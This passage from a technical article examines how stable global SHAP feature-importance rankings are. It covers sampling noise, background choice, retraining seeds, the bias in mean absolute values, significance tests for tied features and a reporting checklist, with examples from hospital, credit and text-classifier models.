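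The reply is still mathematically correct. The Shapley rule gives zero to a feature that changes nothing in any order, and the blood test changes the expected score when the ventilator is unknown. But the answer is right that few doctors would take "contributed 0.5" to mean that the test would have mattered if nobody had known about the ventilator. A doctor who asks what determined this patient's score needs a sufficient set of features, which SHAP doesn't provide.

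The problem is milder in a global summary. Over all four kinds of patient, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.0 for the blood test and 0.5 for the ventilator, which is reasonable because the test separates the extreme scores of 0 and 4. But among ventilated patients alone, both values are 0.5, although the blood test never changes these patients' scores.

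## How stable the ranking is

Any conclusion drawn from a global SHAP ranking depends on the ranking being roughly reproducible. The ranking can change when an analyst repeats the SHAP calculation, uses a different background or mask, explains different cases, or retrains the model. To measure one of these effects, the analyst repeats the analysis several times, changing only that factor, and compares the rankings.

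| Source of variation | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the SHAP estimate | The random subsets of features | Model, background, cases |
| Background or mask | The background sample, or the kind of replacement | Model, subsets, cases |
| Test cases | The cases in the average | Model, background |
| Retraining | The random seed of the training run | Training data, background, cases |

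A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same random choices. Of the sources of variation in the ranking, the choice of test cases takes the least computation to check. The analyst draws rows at random, with replacement, from the existing table of SHAP values and recalculates the averages, without running the model again. Retraining usually takes the most computation.

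Two measures of agreement between rankings are common. Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The Jaccard similarity compares only the top features, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67.

Rank correlation across all features and overlap among the top few can disagree about which model's ranking is more stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training seeds. A linear model had the highest rank correlation, 0.917, while two kinds of tree ensemble averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a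 simple neural network. The tree ensembles gave many features scores near zero, and the order of those features varied randomly between seeds, which lowered the rank correlation without affecting the top five.

### Rerunning the explanation

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a loan applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

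Hwang and colleagues explained predictions on four tabular datasets, using five random backgrounds of 100 rows each. With a transformer trained on one set of 45,000 credit records, an applicant's top feature differed in 43 percent of the pairs of runs. The choice of background rows probably caused nearly all of this variation, because the budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover every combination of the dataset's ten features.

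They also varied the training seed with the explainer fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, of 392 and 988 people, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two larger ones. This fits with chance having more effect on models trained on few cases, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule.

Global averages are usually steadier than these single explanations. Suppose a linear hospital model adds 0.01 to a patient's risk for each heartbeat per minute, and heart rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The average heart rate of 100 background patients will typically differ from the true average by 1.5 beats per minute. This shifts every patient's SHAP value by 0.015, which can reverse the sign for a patient whose heart rate is near the average. But the mean absolute value, about 0.12, changes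 by only 0.0006, because the increases and decreases in absolute value nearly cancel. Explaining more patients wouldn't remove this error, since they all share the same background.

Low variation between runs doesn't guarantee that the background is good. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with the centres of clusters of similar rows, a common way to save computation. The explanations then hardly varied between runs, but they differed from those that used the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit records, the top three features disagreed by more than a set threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for random rows. A small set of cluster centres defines a different value function, so its SHAP values can be consistent with each other and still measure something slightly different.

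A mask token is also identical in every run, so repeating the calculation can't show how much the ranking depends on it. To measure that, the analyst has to rerun the calculation with a different mask token and compare the rankings.

### Why noise lengthens short bars

Errors in estimated SHAP values affect mean absolute scores in a way that averaging can't repair. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is 0 and its estimate has a normally distributed error $e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors average zero, but their absolute values don't:

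$$\mathbb{E}|e| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{e}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)de = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05, the feature's expected score is about 0.04. The same noise barely affects large values:

| True SHAP value | Expected absolute estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |
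| 0.20 | 0.200 |

Explaining more cases reduces the score's random variation but not its bias. If the errors are independent, the feature with a true value of 0 will score about 0.040 ± 0.003 with 100 cases and 0.040 ± 0.0003 with 10,000. More model runs per case reduce the bias, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled subsets. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard deviation to 0.025 and the false score to 0.02.

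This bias can change the order of the bars. Suppose feature A adds 0.03 whichever other features are known, while feature B adds 0.5 in half of all contexts and subtracts 0.5 in the other half, so its SHAP value is 0. If the analyst estimates each SHAP value by averaging the feature's effect over 100 random subsets, A's estimate is exactly 0.03, but B's has a standard deviation of 0.05. B's mean absolute estimate is therefore about 0.04, which ranks it above A. The model does use B through its interactions with other features, but B's rank comes entirely from sampling error.

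Noise can reverse a ranking even when it is equal across features. Suppose one feature adds 0.03 in every case, so its true score is 0.03. The rare drug from the earlier example adds 0.50 for 2 percent of patients and nothing for the rest, so its true score is 0.01. If every estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected scores become 0.047 for the first feature and 0.049 for the drug. The drug's score rises more because most of its true values are zero, where taking absolute values adds the most bias.

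For squared SHAP values, there is a simple correction. If $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are unbiased estimates from two independent runs on the same case, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi_1^2\bigr] = \phi^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi_1\hat\phi_2\bigr] = \phi^2.$$

Averaging the products over a dataset gives the mean squared SHAP value without the added noise. Absolute values have no equally simple correction because their graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the bias is worst.

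Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, develop confidence intervals for global SHAP scores. Their method works directly for the mean squared value. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so for the mean absolute value they use a smoothed version of the score, and the interval covers a slightly different quantity from the one in the usual bar chart. They write that both scores are widely used but that no method of statistical inference previously existed for either.

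### Retraining the model

Correlated features make a ranking especially sensitive to retraining. With the two heart-rate monitors that always agree, one training run might produce the model $2X_1$ and the next $2X_2$. Interventional SHAP would then rank a different monitor first for each model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (carry overlapping information). A ranking of the monitors that is faithful to each model changes after retraining, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one model. The analyst can avoid this conflict by calling the monitors tied.

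The paper also separates the effect of retraining from the effect of the choice of test cases. When each of its 50 training runs used a different split of the data into training and test sets, 37 percent of feature pairs had an unstable order. When the split was fixed and only the seed changed, the figure was 23 percent. The paper attributes about 63 percent of the instability to randomness in training and the rest to the test cases. The second attribution is less certain, because a new split also changes the training data.

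Averaging SHAP scores over several trained models can produce a more stable ranking. In simulations with correlated features, the paper's consensus method kept instability low, and its scores varied by about 1 percent once it combined about 25 models. The average would approach 0.80 for each of the two monitors.

The average ranking across seeds describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A hospital that has installed one particular model needs that model's ranking, even if another seed would have given a different one. Changes in the ranking after retraining matter when someone uses it to draw conclusions about patients, or expects the explanation to still hold after next month's update.

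How much a ranking changes also depends on the type of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for simple neural networks on data from elite football. In the freight study, the top five features of different types of model had an average similarity of 0.44, and the least similar pair shared one of their five features. Changing the type of model therefore altered the tree ensembles' top five more than retraining did, but retraining alone changed the neural network's top five about as much.

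### Text classifiers with different starting weights

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) provides the most detailed evidence for text. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and biographies sorted by profession. The four explanation methods were KernelSHAP and three that use the model's gradients.

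The first test compared two models that differed only in their random starting weights. Both began with the same pretrained network, so only the added classification layers started differently. The two models agreed on 88 to 98 percent of predictions. The second test compared a trained model with an "untrained" one, in which the classification layers had random weights. For each text where the two models made the same prediction, the paper took the 25 percent of tokens that each explanation ranked highest and calculated their Jaccard similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and model:

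| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

A similarity of 65 means that about four in five of the top tokens were the same. Training made a large difference only for SHAP. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the similarity was higher between two trained models than between a trained and an untrained one. The exception was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the untrained model apparently gave every review the same label.

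The paper nevertheless counts SHAP among the methods that failed, partly because the two nearly equivalent trained models had different top tokens. The authors suggest that this happens because text is redundant. If several words in a review praise the film, for example, two models can make the same prediction from different words. The different top tokens would then reflect a real difference between the models.

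The other reason is that SHAP did better than chance on untrained models. On single film sentences, removing 26 percent of the tokens in SHAP's order changed an untrained BERT model's prediction, compared with 49 percent in random order. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because an untrained network still responds to its input and an accurate explanation should identify the tokens it responds to. It does show that a good score on a removal test is not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

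The tests also don't separate the effect of retraining from KernelSHAP's sampling error, which could have changed the token ranking on a second run of the same model. They compare tokens within single texts, so they don't measure how much a word ranking pooled over thousands of texts would change.

### Sentences as players

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, repeated both tests with whole sentences as players, using SHAP and Integrated Gradients on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. With SHAP, sentences gave more similar explanations than tokens for two trained models in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and model. Sentences also separated trained from untrained models more clearly in 10 of the 12. On the Wikipedia articles, however, for all four types of model, tokens gave more similar explanations than sentences for two trained models.

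Sentence rankings may seem more stable than token rankings partly because a review has fewer sentences than tokens. With BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two trained models in 53 percent of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens never was. But if a review has four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, and two random rankings would agree on it a quarter of the time. Two random rankings of 200 tokens would almost never agree on the top 50. Having fewer sentences also makes it easier for their top quarters to have no overlap at all, which is the better result in the test with untrained models.

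Zafar and colleagues also measured sampling error directly, by running SHAP ten times on the same model and text. Sentences were more consistent in every combination, and for film reviews the median gain over tokens was 62 to 67 points out of 100. Since no overlap can exceed 100, the top tokens in at least half of these reviews had an overlap of 38 or less from one run to the next. That is lower than the 68 that the earlier paper found between two separately trained BERT models on film reviews, so the settings probably differed. Still, it shows that sampling error alone can reorder most of a long text's top tokens. (The repeated *TimeSHAP* runs on bank events had similarly large variation.)

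The gain in stability came from using sentences as the players in the Shapley calculation. When Zafar and colleagues instead calculated token values and added them up by sentence, the results often varied more between runs than the token rankings did. An analyst who wants stable rankings therefore needs to group the tokens before running SHAP.

### Newer transformer studies and a change of domain

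Some recent work on transformers does at least part of this checking. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used SHAP to look for words that make a test question unexpectedly hard for one group of students. The researchers suspected that randomness in training could heavily influence the SHAP values, so they trained both models again with another seed. Two runs can expose a serious problem but give only a rough idea of the variation's size.

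*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tests the effect of paraphrasing by replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms in texts given to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It limits KernelSHAP to 100 evaluations per text. If a text has more than 100 tokens, there are more SHAP values to estimate than model outputs to estimate them from, so a change after paraphrasing could easily be sampling error. A fair test would first run SHAP twice on the original text and use the difference between the two runs as a baseline.

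Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, studied a change of domain. They trained four transformers on film reviews and again on tweets labelled for hate speech, then explained the same 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." They report these rank correlations:

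| Model | SHAP | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Each number seems to compare the token rankings of the film and tweet versions of a model. But the methods section defines the correlation as one between SHAP and attention, which would give a single number for each model and domain. If the numbers do compare the two versions, SHAP rankings carried over between domains better than attention rankings, but only moderately well. DeBERTa was the most accurate classifier in both domains and had the lowest correlation.

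These figures don't isolate the effect of the domain, because the two versions also perform different tasks. A word can reasonably matter for hate speech but not for film sentiment. Firmawan and Darnoto used one training seed throughout, so they did not compare two models trained on the same domain. If the rankings from two film-review models also had a correlation of 0.65, changing the domain would have made little difference. The sentences have only 6 to 14 tokens, so swapping a few ranks can change the correlation considerably.

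### When two bars are tied

Suppose a hospital explains 400 patients and gets these scores:

| Channel | Mean absolute SHAP value | Standard deviation across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| Oxygen | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| Blood pressure | 0.030 | 0.05 |

Heart rate has the longest bar, but its lead over oxygen may depend on which patients happened to be in the sample. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker developed tests for this question. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, as oxygen is here, their test for first place reduces to a simple comparison of two averages:

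$$z = \frac{0.060 - 0.055}{\sqrt{0.05^2/400 + 0.05^2/400}} \approx 1.41.$$

At an error rate of 5 percent, $z$ has to exceed 1.96 to rank one feature above another. The $z$ for heart rate and oxygen does not, so they should be called tied for first. Oxygen's lead over blood pressure gives a $z$ of about 7.1, so blood pressure is clearly third.

The same formula gives the number of patients that would probably be needed to separate the first two:

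$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.005}\right)^2 (0.05^2 + 0.05^2) \approx 770.$$

Whether this is worth the computation depends on the purpose. With 100,000 patients, even a lead of 0.001 would pass the test, although few decisions could depend on a difference that small.

The calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both come from the same patients. If patients with large absolute SHAP values for heart rate also tend to have large ones for oxygen, with a correlation of 0.6, $z$ rises to 2.24 and heart rate's lead becomes statistically significant. $z$ falls to 1.12 if the correlation is −0.6, as could happen when the model relies on heart rate for some patients and oxygen for others. An analyst can account for the correlation by calculating the difference between the two absolute values for each patient and testing whether the average difference is above zero.

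For a longer chart, Goldwasser and Hooker test the first place, then the second, and so on, and stop at the first place they can't confirm. A separate test checks whether the top five features are the right ones, in any order. They tried both tests on SHAP estimates for single predictions, using 30 cases from each of five tabular datasets and 50 repetitions. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but often few places passed. On German credit data, with an error rate of 5 percent, the test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

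An analyst shouldn't keep adding samples until one feature's lead over another becomes significant, because each extra test is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker provide two procedures that account for repeated testing. One concentrates the extra computation on features whose order is still unclear. For one person in the Adult census data, it needed only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which was far ahead of the other features.

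*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) instead gives each feature a range of possible ranks. In the hospital example, heart rate and oxygen would each get the range 1 to 2, and blood pressure would get 3. The ranges are simultaneous, meaning that there is, say, a 95 percent probability that all of them contain the true ranks. A reader can therefore pick out the most interesting features afterwards without invalidating the result. However, the ranges can be wide. Goldwasser and Hooker found that their test tended to confirm more places in the ranking than an earlier method based on such ranges.

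None of these tests corrects the upward bias of absolute values. Goldwasser and Hooker assume that the scores are unbiased, but noise gave feature B a score of 0.04 when its true score was 0. With enough cases, B's lead over feature A, which scored 0.03, would be highly significant in a test. The analyst should therefore reduce the error in each SHAP value before testing the averages.

A test across patients also doesn't measure how the ranking changes when the model is retrained. If heart rate ranks first in six of ten training runs and oxygen in the other four, the two are tied for conclusions about patients in general, even if a test on 10,000 patients clearly separates them in one model.

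### What a report should state

Readers can judge these sources of variation only if the author describes how the ranking was made. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The first five items are the model and its output, the features, the baseline, the value function, and the sampling strategy. The other five are the axioms the method satisfies, the computing budget and random seeds, a check with randomized weights or labels, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. They note that the checklist is not an agreed standard.

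They wrote the checklist for explanations of single predictions. It asks whether the values are aggregated or absolute, but a global ranking needs more detail about the cases and the average. An adapted version for a hospital model could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Log odds of deterioration within a day |
| Player | One channel over the whole stay; 14 channels |
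| Value function | Interventional SHAP, estimated with KernelSHAP from 2,000 subsets per patient |
| Background | 1,000 patients drawn at random from the training data |
| Cases pooled | 2,000 new patients, with and without alarms |
| Statistic | Mean absolute SHAP value per patient |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals from resampling patients; range of ranks over five SHAP runs and ten training runs |

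For a ranking of words, the player entry should specify whether the units are word pieces, words or phrases, and how the explainer grouped them. The background entry should specify the mask. The statistic entry should specify whether the average is per occurrence or per document, and give the minimum number of occurrences. If the chart also shows directions, the author should report how stable they are, as *φ-Table* does for its coefficients.

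The uncertainty entry should name the sources of variation it covers. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, a credit model explained with Tree SHAP, the entry on approximation reads "exact computation; no sampling error". That is correct for the calculation, but the example uses 1,000 reference samples and a single trained model. Choosing different samples or retraining the model could change the order of two bars of similar length.
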